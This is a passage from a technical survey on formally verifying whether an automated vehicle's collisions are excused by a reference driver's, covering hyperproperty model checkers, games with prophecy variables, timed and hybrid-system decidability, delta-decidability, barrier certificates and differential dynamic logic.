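No published measurements appear to cover the comparative driving requirement, so the best guide is the tools' performance on other forall-exists problems. Beutner and Finkbeiner tested AutoHyper on models with between 5 and 4,941 states. The largest, a data structure with a known bug, took 96 s, compared with 618 s for HyperQube, the bounded tool of Hsu and colleagues. HyperQube was faster on a mutual-exclusion algorithm with 996 states, finding a violation in 17 s compared with AutoHyper's 282 s, because ten steps were enough to show the violation. The cut-in model has almost 3,000 times as many states as AutoHyper's largest example.

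HyperQube also gave the wrong verdict in two of the 13 cases in that comparison. Anyone using such a result in a safety case would need a way to check it independently.

Tools have improved a lot since then. Pacheco (2026) compared OmegaHyper, a reworked version of AutoHyper, with five other tools on 120 problems, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 s per problem. OmegaHyper solved 113. It solved 37 that none of the bounded tools could, 34 of which required a proof that no counterexample or witness exists. It failed on four problems that bounded tools solved, all of which had short counterexamples or witnesses in very large models.

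The number of states alone does not predict the running time well. OmegaHyper took 84 s to prove one property of a system with about 10¹⁴ combined states, but needed 797 s for another with about 10¹¹. For a violated property of a system with about 10¹⁵ states, it took 729 s, while HyperLasso, a bounded tool, found a counterexample in half a second.

OmegaHyper reaches sizes in this range, which includes 1.7 × 10¹¹ pairs, partly by not listing the values of variables that never change during a run or whose values are chosen afresh at every step. In Pacheco's main example, this reduces 9,342 states to 731. The tool still has to list the values of variables that evolve from one step to the next, which in a driving model are the gap, the speeds and the lateral position. It would therefore have to list most of the 14.4 million states before the check begins. Pacheco reports that some of the largest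 benchmarks fail at this stage.

The strict reading looks more feasible to check. According to Beutner and Finkbeiner, the earlier tool MCHyper can check formulas without quantifier alternation on circuits with thousands of latches, which store one bit each. The paired cut-in model needs 39 bits plus a few for timers and the step count. The number of states therefore wouldn't rule out the check, though the arithmetic of braking could still make it hard.

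### Checking the lenient reading as a game

Another method avoids complementation by treating the lenient requirement as a game. The challenger moves the automated vehicle and its surroundings forward by one step, and the responder answers with one step of the reference driver. They alternate until the scenario ends. The responder wins if the two drives satisfy the part of the formula after the quantifiers, so a vehicle crash must have a matching reference crash. Beutner, Finkbeiner and Göbl (2024) explain in *Visualizing Game-Based Certificates for Hyperproperty Verification* that the two players can use different models, so the vehicle and the reference driver don't have to share one.

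If the responder has a winning strategy, the vehicle meets the lenient requirement, because the strategy constructs a witness for every drive. The strategy is also a certificate that others can check without repeating the search. Beutner and colleagues built a tool that lets the user play the challenger and try to beat the computed strategy, but so far the tool handles only small models.

The reverse doesn't hold. In the lorry example, the vehicle meets the lenient requirement but the responder loses. Before the second car moves, the responder has to choose whether the reference driver brakes or swerves. If the responder chooses braking, the challenger keeps the second car in its lane, and the reference driver stops in time. If the responder chooses swerving, the challenger sends the second car across, and the reference driver gets past. In both cases, the vehicle's collision with the lorry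 has no match in the game. A crashing reference drive does exist for the sequence the challenger chose, but the responder would have had to know that sequence in advance to pick it.

The set-based algorithm avoids this problem because it keeps both reactions as possibilities until the end. The game takes less computation because the responder must choose one state at a time.

This failure is rare in random tests. Beutner and Finkbeiner generated random models and formulas. The model satisfied the formula in 61.1% of cases, and the game method verified this in 60.4% of all cases. In theory, the method's running time grows polynomially with the size of the model, but it was slower than inclusion checking in their experiments because the program they used always builds the entire game. For one vehicle and one reference driver, the game can have a position for every pair of states.

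For driving, the responder's defeat can also be seen as the fairer verdict. If the vehicle's behaviour depends entirely on its surroundings, a winning strategy describes a single driver, permitted by the model and without knowledge of the future, who crashes in every scenario in which the vehicle crashes. No such driver exists in the lorry example, because anyone who brakes or swerves avoids one of the two collisions, while the vehicle has both. Without help for the responder, the game therefore checks the intermediate requirement that fixes the driver before the scenario. A regulator who finds the lenient reading too generous could adopt the game as the rule.

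### Prophecy variables

To check the lenient reading itself, the responder needs information about the future. A prophecy variable supplies it by making the challenger announce something about later moves. In the lorry example, let cross be true when the second car crosses in front of the vehicle, and add a new fact p to the vehicle's model, which the challenger can set freely at every step. If ψ is the part of the comparative formula after the quantifiers, the new formula is:

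**∀π ∃π'. G(p_π ↔ F cross_π) → ψ**

The condition before the arrow requires p to be true exactly when the second car will cross, now or later. The challenger must now set p in the first step, which commits it to a prediction about the second car. The responder brakes if p is true and swerves if it is false, and wins in every case. If the challenger keeps to the prediction, the reference driver crashes, which provides the witness for the vehicle's collision. If the challenger breaks it, the condition is false and the responder wins automatically.

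The addition doesn't change what the requirement means. The quantifier ∀π covers every way of setting p. On the trace where p is set correctly, the new formula imposes the same constraint as the old one. Every other setting makes the condition false, so the formula imposes no constraint there.

One announcement at the start isn't always enough. Winter and Zimmermann (2025), in *Prophecies all the Way*, give an example in which the responder must match the challenger's next move at every step and so needs a new announcement each time. Earlier work by Beutner and Finkbeiner shows that whenever a finite model satisfies a forall-exists formula, some finite set of prophecies lets the responder win. In 2023, the available methods for finding these prophecies automatically were limited to models with about 20 states, but an engineer who knows the scenario can often guess what the responder needs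 to know, such as whether the second car will cross.

Two papers from 2025 extend the games to formulas with any number of quantifier alternations. In a formula of the form ∃π ∀π', the choice of π must not depend on π', but in the simple game it can, because the player who chooses π step by step may see part of π'. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, solve this by hiding from each player all the traces that come later in the formula.

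Beutner and Finkbeiner's result also gives a complete game for the lenient reading, without prophecies. The negated requirement is that some vehicle crash is matched by no reference run, which has the form ∃π ∀π'. One player chooses the vehicle's drive without seeing the reference driver, and they prove that this player has a winning strategy exactly if the requirement is broken. In the lorry example, the player doesn't know whether the reference driver has braked when deciding whether the second car crosses. Neither choice guarantees that the vehicle's crash goes unmatched, so the player has no winning strategy and the vehicle meets the requirement. However, algorithms for games with hidden information usually track the set of states the hidden player could be in, which brings back the exponentially many sets.

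Winter and Zimmermann instead extend prophecies to any number of alternations. They prove that a finite set of prophecies is always enough in their game, which Beutner and Finkbeiner only conjecture for theirs. To keep the prophecies from revealing anything about traces that a player isn't supposed to see, Winter and Zimmermann have to complement automata again.

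## Why do continuous time and motion defeat automatic checking?

A finite model rounds every gap, speed and moment to a grid, but real cars pass through all the values in between. A model with real numbers is more faithful, but it has infinitely many states, so a computer can't check them one at a time. If only time is continuous, an algorithm can still check the strict reading, but no algorithm can check the lenient reading for every model. If motion is continuous too, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the vehicle collides, so neither reading can be checked in every case. Tools then have to approximate, and a careless approximation of the reference driver can lead a tool to accept a collision that breaks the requirement.

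### Clocks that measure real time

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with a fixed number of clocks, which all run at the same speed. A transition can require a clock's reading to lie in a certain range, and it can reset clocks to zero.

In the simplified motorway example, a driver closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 17 m ahead has to start full braking within 1.04 s to avoid a collision. A timed automaton can represent this scenario without positions or speeds. The cut-in starts a clock, the reference driver brakes when the clock reads between 0.75 and 1.5 s, and the run counts as a collision if braking starts after 1.04 s.

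For the strict reading, an algorithm can again run the two models in parallel and look for a scenario in which the vehicle crashes and the reference driver escapes. Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata, proved that such a search always gives an answer. A timed automaton compares its clocks only with a few fixed whole numbers, which might count hundredths of a second. Up to the largest of these numbers, two sets of clock readings lead to the same behaviour if they have the same whole-number parts and the clocks will reach their next whole numbers in the same order, so the search has only finitely many cases to check. The problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (Ho, Zhou and Jones, 2018).

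Checking the lenient reading is an inclusion problem. Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can decide, for every timed automaton, whether it accepts all timed sequences. That question is the special case of inclusion in which the vehicle may crash in every scenario, so inclusion is undecidable too.

On a finite model, the algorithm could track the set of states the reference driver might be in. With real-valued time, this set can grow without limit. Suppose the car ahead taps its brakes several times, and the reference driver notices one of the taps, which the model does not specify, and brakes exactly 1 s later. To determine when the driver might brake, the algorithm has to store the exact time of every tap in the last second, and continuous time allows any number of taps in a second.

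There are three useful exceptions:

- **One run per scenario.** If the surroundings determine everything the reference driver does, as in both models of Regulation 157, inclusion is decidable. The algorithm only has to swap the driver's crashing and crash-free outcomes to get the scenarios without a witness. A driver with a hidden choice of reaction time doesn't qualify, even if that choice determines everything else.
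- **One clock.** If the reference driver has a single clock and the traces are finite, the problem is decidable, but the worst-case running time outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height. If the driver can also make moves that leave no entry in the sequence, the problem is undecidable again.
- **A time limit.** If every scenario ends before a fixed time, the lenient reading is decidable for all timed automata.

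Ho and colleagues study HyperMTL, which adds time intervals to HyperLTL. For example, F_[0,3] coll means that a collision happens within 3 time units. They show that without a time limit, model checking is decidable for formulas with only one kind of quantifier, but a single alternation between quantifiers makes it undecidable in general. The time limit matters most here, because a cut-in test ends after a few seconds anyway.

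The proof for bounded time cuts the timeline into pieces one unit long and stacks them. "Exactly one unit earlier" then means "at the same place, one layer down". The algorithm only has to track the order of events within a finite stack, so the problem becomes one about ordinary untimed sequences. This works even though a bounded stretch of time can contain any number of events.

*Deciding branching hyperproperties for real time systems* (Deka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to formulas that can choose a new run partway through another one, as in HyperCTL*. It also covers systems under continuous observation, where a trace records the state during every interval and not just at separate events. The problem is likewise undecidable without a time limit and decidable with one.

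### Logics for continuous signals

Clocks can't represent a gap that shrinks faster or slower depending on how hard a driver brakes. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued quantities that change over continuous time, so it can express "the gap reaches zero within 3 s". In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues added quantifiers over traces to STL to create HyperSTL. It can express the comparative requirement directly in terms of gaps and speeds, but they used it for testing. Ho and colleagues say that a model checker for HyperSTL would be very difficult to build.

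Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, added probabilities and checked their formulas by sampling. One example is a Toyota engine controller with uncertain parameters. They used a few hundred simulated runs to bound, with 99% confidence, how much its behaviour varies. Sampling suits a probabilistic reading of the requirement, but it can't establish that a vehicle meets the requirement in every scenario.

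Checking STL formulas against a model is undecidable in general, even for single traces. In *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make it decidable by assuming that signals stay constant between clock ticks. They can then translate the formulas into ordinary temporal logic and use an existing model checker. But a gap closing at 10 m/s shrinks by 1 cm between ticks one millisecond apart, so a verdict that depends on less than a centimetre is unreliable.

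### Why motion makes collisions undecidable

A hybrid system, such as a car whose controller switches between cruising and braking, combines continuous motion with discrete switches. In the 1990s, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed that it is undecidable whether such a system can reach a given state, even for systems only slightly more general than timed automata. *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar result by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli for simple continuous systems. The problem affects both readings of the comparative requirement, because if the reference driver never collides in any scenario, both require that the vehicle never collides.

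The proof uses motion to simulate a counter machine, a program that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test for zero. Counter machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every counter machine whether it eventually halts. A hybrid system can simulate the machine with three distances *x*, *y* and *z*. If the counters contain *m* and *n*, then *x* = 2^−*m* metres, *y* = 2^−*n* metres and *z* = 0.

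1. To add one to the first counter, let *x* shrink at 2 m/s while *z* grows at 1 m/s, and switch when *x* reaches zero. Now *z* is half the old *x*, so it represents *m* + 1. From here on, *z* stores the counter and *x* is the spare distance.
2. To subtract one, let *x* shrink at 1 m/s while *z* grows at 2 m/s. This doubles the stored distance.
3. To test for zero, check whether the stored distance is exactly 1 m.
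4. Let *y* stand still during all of this. To change the second counter, treat *y* in the same way.

The program's current instruction is the discrete part of the state. If the halting instruction steers the vehicle into a wall, the vehicle crashes if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether the vehicle will crash could therefore solve the halting problem.

No real car works like this, because after 30 additions the stored distance is less than a nanometre, and the construction needs an unlimited number of switches. The result rules out a single algorithm that works for all hybrid systems, but particular systems can still be easy to check. In a single cut-in with constant deceleration and a fixed number of switches, all the distances are polynomials in speeds, gaps and times. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real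 numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers, including statements of the forall-exists form.

The difficulty is then the running time, which for the standard method is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, tried the method on a polynomial model of a small steered vehicle, covering half a second of motion. The computer algebra system Mathematica timed out on the whole problem but solved it for each coordinate separately in under 30 s.

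A collision requires the two cars to overlap both lengthwise and sideways, so checking each overlap with a separate query isn't enough to show that a reference driver crashes. One reaction might produce the lengthwise overlap and a different one the sideways overlap. Both queries would then have a witness, even though no single driver crashes.

Steering also brings in sines and cosines, which aren't polynomials. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, point out that adding the sine function makes even statements of the form "there are numbers such that …" undecidable if the numbers can be arbitrarily large. They leave the question open for numbers in a bounded range, but expect such statements to be undecidable there too.

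### Inner and outer approximations

Tools usually compute the set of states that a system can reach, but rarely exactly. An outer approximation contains all true behaviours and perhaps some impossible ones, while an inner approximation contains only true behaviours but may miss some. An outer approximation is enough to prove that a vehicle never collides, because if no behaviour in the larger set collides, no true behaviour does.

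A proof of the comparative requirement needs different approximations for the two drives:

| Reading | Vehicle's runs | Reference driver's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | outer | inner |
| Strict | outer | outer |

The approximation of the vehicle's behavior must include every possible crash. Under the lenient reading, a crash by the reference driver excuses the vehicle, so the tool may count only those reference-driver crashes that can really happen. Under the strict reading, an escape by the reference driver counts against the vehicle, so the tool must not miss any possible escape.

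Suppose the closing speed is again 10 m/s and the reference driver's delay ranges from 0.75 to 1.5 s. The slowest driver needs 21.58 m, so at a gap of 22 m every reference run avoids the collision. An automated vehicle with a delay of 1.6 s needs 22.58 m and hits the other car, which breaks the requirement under both readings.

Suppose a tool divides time into blocks of 0.2 s and records only the block in which the reference driver starts to brake. An outer approximation has to include every block that overlaps the driver's range of delays, so it runs from 0.6 to 1.6 s. It therefore includes a driver with a delay of 1.6 s, who crashes at 22 m. The model allows no such driver, but the tool accepts the crash as a witness and excuses the vehicle.

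An inner approximation includes only the blocks that lie completely inside the range, which cover delays from 0.8 to 1.4 s. Its slowest driver needs 20.58 m, so it contains no crash at 22 m and gives no false excuse. But it also misses some real excuses, because it leaves out drivers such as one with a delay of 1.45 s, who crashes at a gap of 21 m. If the vehicle also crashes at 21 m, the proof fails even though the lenient reading permits the collision.

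Under the strict reading, the outer approximation is the safe choice. Its fastest driver has a delay of 0.6 s and escapes from 12.58 m, so the tool requires the vehicle to escape from that distance too. Because the true limit is 14.08 m, the tool may reject a vehicle that meets the requirement, but any vehicle it passes does meet it. With the inner approximation, the limit would be 14.58 m, and the tool would wrongly pass a vehicle that needs 14.5 m.

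Goubault and Putot state that, in general, ensuring every computed solution is genuine requires outer approximations for the "for all" variables and inner approximations for the "there is" variables. They also note that far fewer methods exist for inner approximations than for outer ones. The lenient reading depends on inner approximations, which are harder to compute.

### Finding a witness for a whole range of scenarios

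A tool can find inner approximations by measuring how strongly each quantity affects the result. Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, use a formula of this kind, which also works for the cut-in. Let *h* be the distance by which the reference driver falls short, with *d* for the gap and τ for the delay:

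*h = 10τ + 6.58 − d*

The driver crashes if *h* is positive. At the midpoints of the gap range (17 to 19 m) and the delay range, *d* = 18 m and τ = 1.125 s, *h* is −0.17 m. Varying the delay can move *h* by up to 3.75 m in either direction, and varying the gap can offset at most 1 m of that, which leaves 2.75 m. So for each gap in the range, every value of *h* between −2.92 and 2.58 m is produced by some delay. Some of these values are positive, so every gap from 17 to 19 m has a reference run with a collision. The tool has established this without trying the gaps one by one.

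If the closing speed also varies, from 9.9 to 10.1 m/s, the effect of the delay depends on the speed. The tool may choose the delay but not the gap or the speed, so the formula uses the smallest possible effect for the delay and the largest possible effects for the other two. The guaranteed shortfall drops to 2.26 m, a cautious estimate that is 4 cm below the exact value of 2.30 m.

For a larger range of scenarios, the algorithm of Goubault and colleagues divides the range into boxes. It marks a box as solved if the requirement holds throughout, or as excluded if it fails throughout. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half, until the boxes reach a chosen minimum size. This can find several separate regions of solutions, which a search around a single point would miss. The boxes left undecided form a thin layer between the scenarios in which the requirement certainly holds and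 those in which it certainly fails.

The method handles any number of quantifier alternations, but its quantifiers range over numbers, not functions of time. A driver who can vary the braking continuously has infinitely many choices to make. Goubault and Putot reduce these to a finite list by keeping each input constant over short intervals. The behaviour this leaves out doesn't matter for the reference driver under the lenient reading, because the remaining runs are still genuine. But the requirement covers everything the other road users might do, so a proof that considers only their stepwise movements is incomplete.

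### When the reference driver misses by a millimetre

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reference driver with a fixed delay of 1.15 s needs 18.079 m to avoid a collision. If the gap is 18.08 m, this driver avoids the other car by about 1 mm, so a vehicle that crashes there breaks the requirement. If the gap were 2 mm shorter, the reference driver would crash too, and the vehicle would not break the requirement. A tool has to calculate to within a millimetre to tell the two cases apart, and no sensor on a motorway measures gaps that precisely.

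The tool needs more digits for cases closer to the boundary, and for a case exactly on it, numerical calculation may never give an answer. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a number defined by a computer program. Its nth binary digit is 1 if the program has halted by step n and 0 otherwise. The number can be calculated to any precision by running the program long enough. But it is exactly zero only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

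Their solution is to accept a small error, δ. They consider statements about real numbers in which every quantifier has a bounded range, and strengthen each statement slightly by replacing every condition *t* > 0 with *t* > δ. Their algorithm returns either that the original statement is true or that the strengthened one is false. When both answers are correct, it may return either. It always stops, even if the statement alternates between "for all" and "there is" and contains sines or solutions of differential equations.

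For the comparative requirement, let *m*_av(*s*, *a*) be the distance by which the automated vehicle avoids a collision in scenario *s* on run *a*, with a negative value if it falls short. Let *m*_ref(*s*, *r*) be the same for the reference driver on run *r*. The lenient reading is then:

*For every s and a there is an r such that m_av(s, a) > 0 or m_ref(s, r) ≤ 0.*

The strengthened version is:

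*For every s and a there is an r such that m_av(s, a) > δ or m_ref(s, r) ≤ −δ.*

The vehicle now has to avoid the collision by more than δ, unless some reference run falls short by at least δ.

The proof turns the statement into a single number. It replaces "for every" by a minimum, "there is" by a maximum, and "or" by the larger of two values:

*α = min over s and a of the max over r of max(m_av(s, a), −m_ref(s, r))*

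No algorithm can always decide whether α is exactly zero, but it is enough to calculate α with an error of less than δ/4 and compare the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, α must be positive, so the requirement holds. If it is smaller, α must be below δ, so the strengthened requirement fails.

Suppose a vehicle with a delay of 1.2 s needs a gap of 18.58 m to avoid a collision, and a reference driver needs up to 21.58 m. The worst gap is halfway between, at 20.08 m, where the vehicle has 1.5 m to spare and the slowest reference driver is 1.5 m short, so α = 1.5 m. With δ = 5 cm, the algorithm is certain to confirm the requirement.

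A vehicle with exactly the same range of delays as the reference driver gets a different result. It meets the lenient requirement, because each of its crashes has an identical reference run. But at a gap of 21.58 m both just touch the other car, so α = 0. The algorithm can't confirm the requirement and reports that the strengthened version fails. To guarantee that the algorithm confirms it, the vehicle would have to manage with a gap 2δ shorter. With δ = 5 cm and a closing speed of 10 m/s, this means reacting only 0.01 s faster than the slowest reference driver.

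A regulator could instead weaken the requirement by δ. A collision would then be excused if some reference run escaped by no more than δ, or if the vehicle fell short by less than δ. The algorithm would report either that the weakened requirement holds or that the original one fails. Weakening therefore suits an authority that wants to be sure before it rejects a vehicle, while a manufacturer who wants to prove that a vehicle passes would use the strengthened requirement.

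The version above uses the same *s* for both drives, whereas the HyperLTL version gives each drive its own surroundings and requires them to be equal. That requirement fails in the system of Gao and colleagues, where *x* = *y* becomes −|*x* − *y*| ≥ 0. The strengthened condition, −|*x* − *y*| ≥ δ, can never be true, so no reference run could serve as a witness.

Thresholds cause a milder problem. If a driver model brakes only when the time to collision is below 2 s, the formula has to treat "below 2 s" and "at least 2 s" as separate cases. Strengthening shrinks both cases by δ and leaves a narrow band between them where the reference driver has no run. Under the lenient reading, a collision by the vehicle in that band cannot be excused.

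Gao and colleagues show that the relaxed problem is PSPACE-complete for statements with differential equations whose rates of change are well behaved (Lipschitz-continuous). This is the same complexity class as the lenient check on a finite graph. Removing either the error δ or the bounded ranges makes the problem undecidable for computable functions in general. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the same idea to hybrid systems within fixed limits.

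The solver dReal, which grew out of this work, handles quantified statements only in the exists-forall form, according to Goubault and Putot. The lenient requirement has the forall-exists form, but its negation is exists-forall, so an engineer can use dReal to search for a violation. If dReal proves that none exists, the vehicle meets the requirement.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety without computing the reachable states. It is a function *B* of the system's state that is at most zero in every starting state, is positive in every bad state and never increases from one step to the next. *B* therefore stays at or below zero throughout every run, so no run can reach a bad state.

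Anand and colleagues extend this idea from single runs to several runs at once. Time advances in steps, but positions and speeds remain real numbers, so their method needs no grid. For the lenient reading, let *x* be the state of the vehicle and *y* that of the reference driver. The input *w* contains the vehicle's choices and the movements of other road users, which both drives share, and *u* contains the reference driver's choices. The conditions are:

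- *B*(*x*, *y*) ≤ 0 for every pair of starting states that belong to the same scenario.
- *B*(*x*, *y*) > 0 for every pair in which the scenario has ended with a vehicle crash and an escape by the reference driver.
- For every *x*, *w* and *y*, there is a *u* such that *B*(*x*′, *y*′) ≤ *B*(*x*, *y*), where *x*′ and *y*′ are the next states.

For the strict reading, the last condition has to hold for every *u*.

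The lenient formula requires a reference run to exist, but the last condition must hold for every state *y*, and only the input *u* can be chosen. If the method could also choose *y*, it might find a good input for that state but none for the next one. Because the condition covers every state, a suitable input is available at every step.

The reference driver therefore chooses each input from the current states and the latest *w*, without knowing what comes later. This is the game from the previous section without prophecy variables. A certificate thus proves more than the lenient reading requires, and no certificate exists for the example with the broken-down lorry.

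To find *B*, Anand and colleagues assume that polynomials describe the motion and the sets of states. Standard optimization software can then search for a polynomial *B* of a chosen degree for which certain expressions are sums of squares and so can't be negative. A failed search is inconclusive, since a certificate of higher degree or another form might still exist. A driver model with thresholds isn't a single polynomial, so applying this method to it would need further work.

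The method was tried on two small systems. One is a heating controller that should keep a room between 20 and 25 °C from any starting temperature within half a degree of 21 °C. The formula for this requirement has only "for all" quantifiers, like the strict reading, and the software found a certificate in about 19 seconds.

The other example has the forall-exists form. A vehicle carries cash along a single-lane road, and an observer who can measure its speed only to within 0.15 units must not learn whether it started from a secret location. Every run from a secret start therefore needs a matching run from another start whose speed stays within 0.15 units of the first run's. The software took about 35 s to find a quadratic certificate and a rule that sets the second vehicle's acceleration to 0.983 times the square of the first vehicle's speed, minus the square of the second's, plus the first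 vehicle's acceleration.

The published rule can require more acceleration than the model allows. If the first vehicle travels at 0.5 without accelerating and the second travels at 0.36, the rule gives the second an acceleration of about 0.12, but the model allows at most 0.04. The property still holds, because the second vehicle can start at the same speed as the first and copy its acceleration. In a comparison of drivers, though, such a rule could make the reference driver crash in a way the model doesn't allow, which would wrongly excuse the vehicle. A certificate for the lenient reading therefore also needs a check that the driver model permits every input the certificate gives the reference driver.

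## How far do deductive proofs get?

The main logic for deductive proofs about moving vehicles can express both readings of the comparative requirement, as long as a few stored numbers describe the scenario. Researchers have used it to compare two cars, but someone had to supply the central idea of each proof.

### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic describes a vehicle and its controller as a program. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives these building blocks:

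- x := e gives the variable x the value of e.
- ?Q continues if the condition Q is true and otherwise discards the run.
- x′ = v, v′ = a & Q lets position and speed change continuously for any length of time, as long as Q stays true. The mark ′ stands for the rate of change.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs either of them, and α* repeats α any number of times.

The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run.

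Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the logic with a train at position x that must stop before point e. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the train either brakes at rate B or accelerates. It may accelerate only if it could do so for T seconds and still stop in time. If ctrl is this decision and plant is the train's motion until the next one, the safety claim is:

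*x + v²/(2B) ≤ e → [(ctrl; plant)\*] x ≤ e*

The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and stays true through every cycle. Here it is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. Checking one cycle is enough to prove safety for any number of cycles.

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for this logic. According to Platzer, it was instrumental in verifying ground robot controllers, railway controllers and an aircraft collision avoidance system.

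### Two drives in one formula

Let av and ref be programs for the automated vehicle and the reference driver. Each has its own variables for position and speed, and both read the numbers that describe the scenario without changing them. The two readings are then:

- **Strict:** [av][ref] (coll_av → coll_ref)
- **Lenient:** [av]⟨ref⟩ (coll_av → coll_ref)

The programs run one after the other, although the formula compares two drives that start at the same moment. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the programs change separate variables, running them one after the other gives the same pairs of end states as running them side by side.

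The formulas describe only end states, so each program must record in a variable whether a collision occurred. Each program also needs a final test that the scenario's time limit has passed. Without this test, continuous motion could stop at any moment, and a reference drive that ended after 0.1 s would count as an escape.

However, both drives must have the same scenario. A state consists of finitely many real numbers, which can describe a car that cuts in at 18 m and holds 15 m/s. But if the other car can brake and steer freely, its behaviour is a function of time. After av has run, the state contains the other car's final position but not how it got there, so that car's behaviour must be chosen again when ref runs. The strict formula then requires the reference driver to crash whatever the other car does, while the lenient formula requires a crash for at least one possible behaviour. These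 are the two comparisons that fix only the starting state, and both can give absurd verdicts.

One remedy is to store a finite description, such as the other car's deceleration in each of ten half-second intervals. Another is to put both drives into a single program, with the other car's acceleration as a shared variable. This works for the strict reading, because a single "for every run" covers all the choices. The lenient reading needs "for every" for the road users and "there is" for the reference driver. Alternating between these two quantifiers in every control cycle requires a logic of games, and the reference driver then has to react without knowing the future.

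Another possibility is the logic in *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), whose programs run truly in parallel, exchange messages and record them in a history of any length. If the other car reported every change in its braking, a formula could require the same history in both drives. This would cover any finite list of changes, but not braking that varies continuously. No one appears to have applied the logic to a reference driver.

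### Comparing two cars at the same place

Kolčák and colleagues wanted to prove statements such as "braking earlier leads to a lower collision speed". In their main example, two cars start from rest and drive towards a wall at distance 1. One accelerates at 1 and the other at 2, and the goal is to compare their speeds at impact.

A car with constant acceleration *a* has speed √(2*a*) after travelling a distance of 1, so the impact speeds are √2 and 2. But a method that relies on solving the equations of motion fails if the solutions are too complicated for the logic.

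Even if the second car always has the greater acceleration, and so is faster at any given time, it doesn't follow that it hits the wall faster, because the cars hit the wall at different times. The second car arrives after 1 unit of time, while the first has until about 1.41 to gain speed. If the first car's acceleration jumped to 10 as soon as the second had hit the wall, the first would hit it harder, at a speed of about 3.3, even though its acceleration was lower the whole time both cars were moving.

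The solution is to stretch time for one of the cars so that the two can be compared at the same place. A time-stretching function has to start at zero, always increase and have a continuous rate of change. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the speeds of two cars that are already moving. Multiplying all of car 2's rates of change by *v*₁/*v*₂ makes its position change at the rate *v*₁, as car 1's does. The two cars then pass every point together, and car 2's acceleration changes from *a*₂ to *a*₂*v*₁/*v*₂.

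The synchronization rule uses two quantities as clocks, *g*₁ for the first system and *g*₂ for the second. In all the case studies, these are the cars' positions. The rule has five premises:

1. The clocks are equal at the start.
2. *g*₁ strictly increases throughout the first system's motion.
3. *g*₂ strictly increases throughout the second system's motion.
4. The clocks are equal whenever the exit condition holds, for example when both cars are at the wall.
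5. In the merged system, with time stretched for the second part, the desired comparison is true whenever the exit condition holds.

From these, the rule derives the same comparison for the two original systems run one after the other. The proof needs only the ratio of the clocks' rates, so nobody has to write down the stretching function, which may be too complicated to express in the logic.

The rule doesn't apply directly to cars that start from rest, because their positions aren't yet increasing at the start. The first case study in KeYmaera X therefore has the faster car already moving, and the proof needs the slower one to be moving too. It shows that a car with at least as much starting speed and constant acceleration as another is at least as fast when both have travelled the same distance. The difference in speed is hard to work with directly. Kolčák and colleagues instead used an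 equation in which *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting speeds:

*a₁(v₂² − w₂²) = a₂(v₁² − w₁²)*

They found it by searching through polynomials of a given form and had no intuitive explanation for it. The explanation is that a car accelerating at *a* over a distance *x* satisfies v² − w² = 2*ax*, so both sides equal 2*a*₁*a*₂*x*.

The second case study compares two objects slowed by different kinds of drag. One decelerates at a rate equal to its speed and the other at a rate equal to its speed squared. Solving their equations requires exponentials and logarithms, which KeYmaera X can't express. After synchronization, the second object's lead in speed changes at the rate *v* − *v*², where *v* is the second object's speed. This rate isn't negative as long as *v* is between 0 and 1, so the second object stays at least as fast as the first at every point.

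In the third, a car's engine provides less acceleration above a certain speed. The proof compares the car with a simpler model that keeps the higher acceleration throughout, and shows that the simpler model is at least as fast at every position. The proof synchronizes the two models in stages, before and after the engine changes mode.

All three are claims about given equations of motion, and they have the same forall-forall form as the strict reading. They also suit comparing severity, such as requiring that the vehicle hit an obstacle no faster than the reference driver would. The gap can serve as the clock if the obstacle stands still or moves at constant speed.

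Kolčák and colleagues also propose using such results to reduce testing. If a model becomes less safe as a parameter grows, only the parameter's largest value needs to be tested.

### Refinement and the search for a witness

Loos and Platzer added a relation between programs to the logic. In *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, Prebet and Platzer (2024) define α ≤ β as true in a state if every end state that α can reach from there is one that β can also reach from there. This is a forall-exists claim about end states. The relation lets an engineer prove safety for a simple model and carry the result over to a more realistic one. In one of their examples, a car whose controller runs at least every *T* seconds refines a car whose controller always runs before a critical event.

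Plain refinement requires too much of an automated vehicle, because the reference driver would have to reach the same position and speed. One can remove this by adding a step called forget, which overwrites everything except the scenario and the collision record with arbitrary values. The lenient reading then becomes:

*(av; ?coll; forget) ≤ (ref; ?coll; forget)*

Both programs can use the same variables here because the relation starts each from the same state. If the vehicle can collide in a scenario, the left side reaches an end state with that scenario, so the right side must reach it too. In Prebet and Platzer's version of the logic, the state also includes current rates of change, so forget must overwrite those as well.

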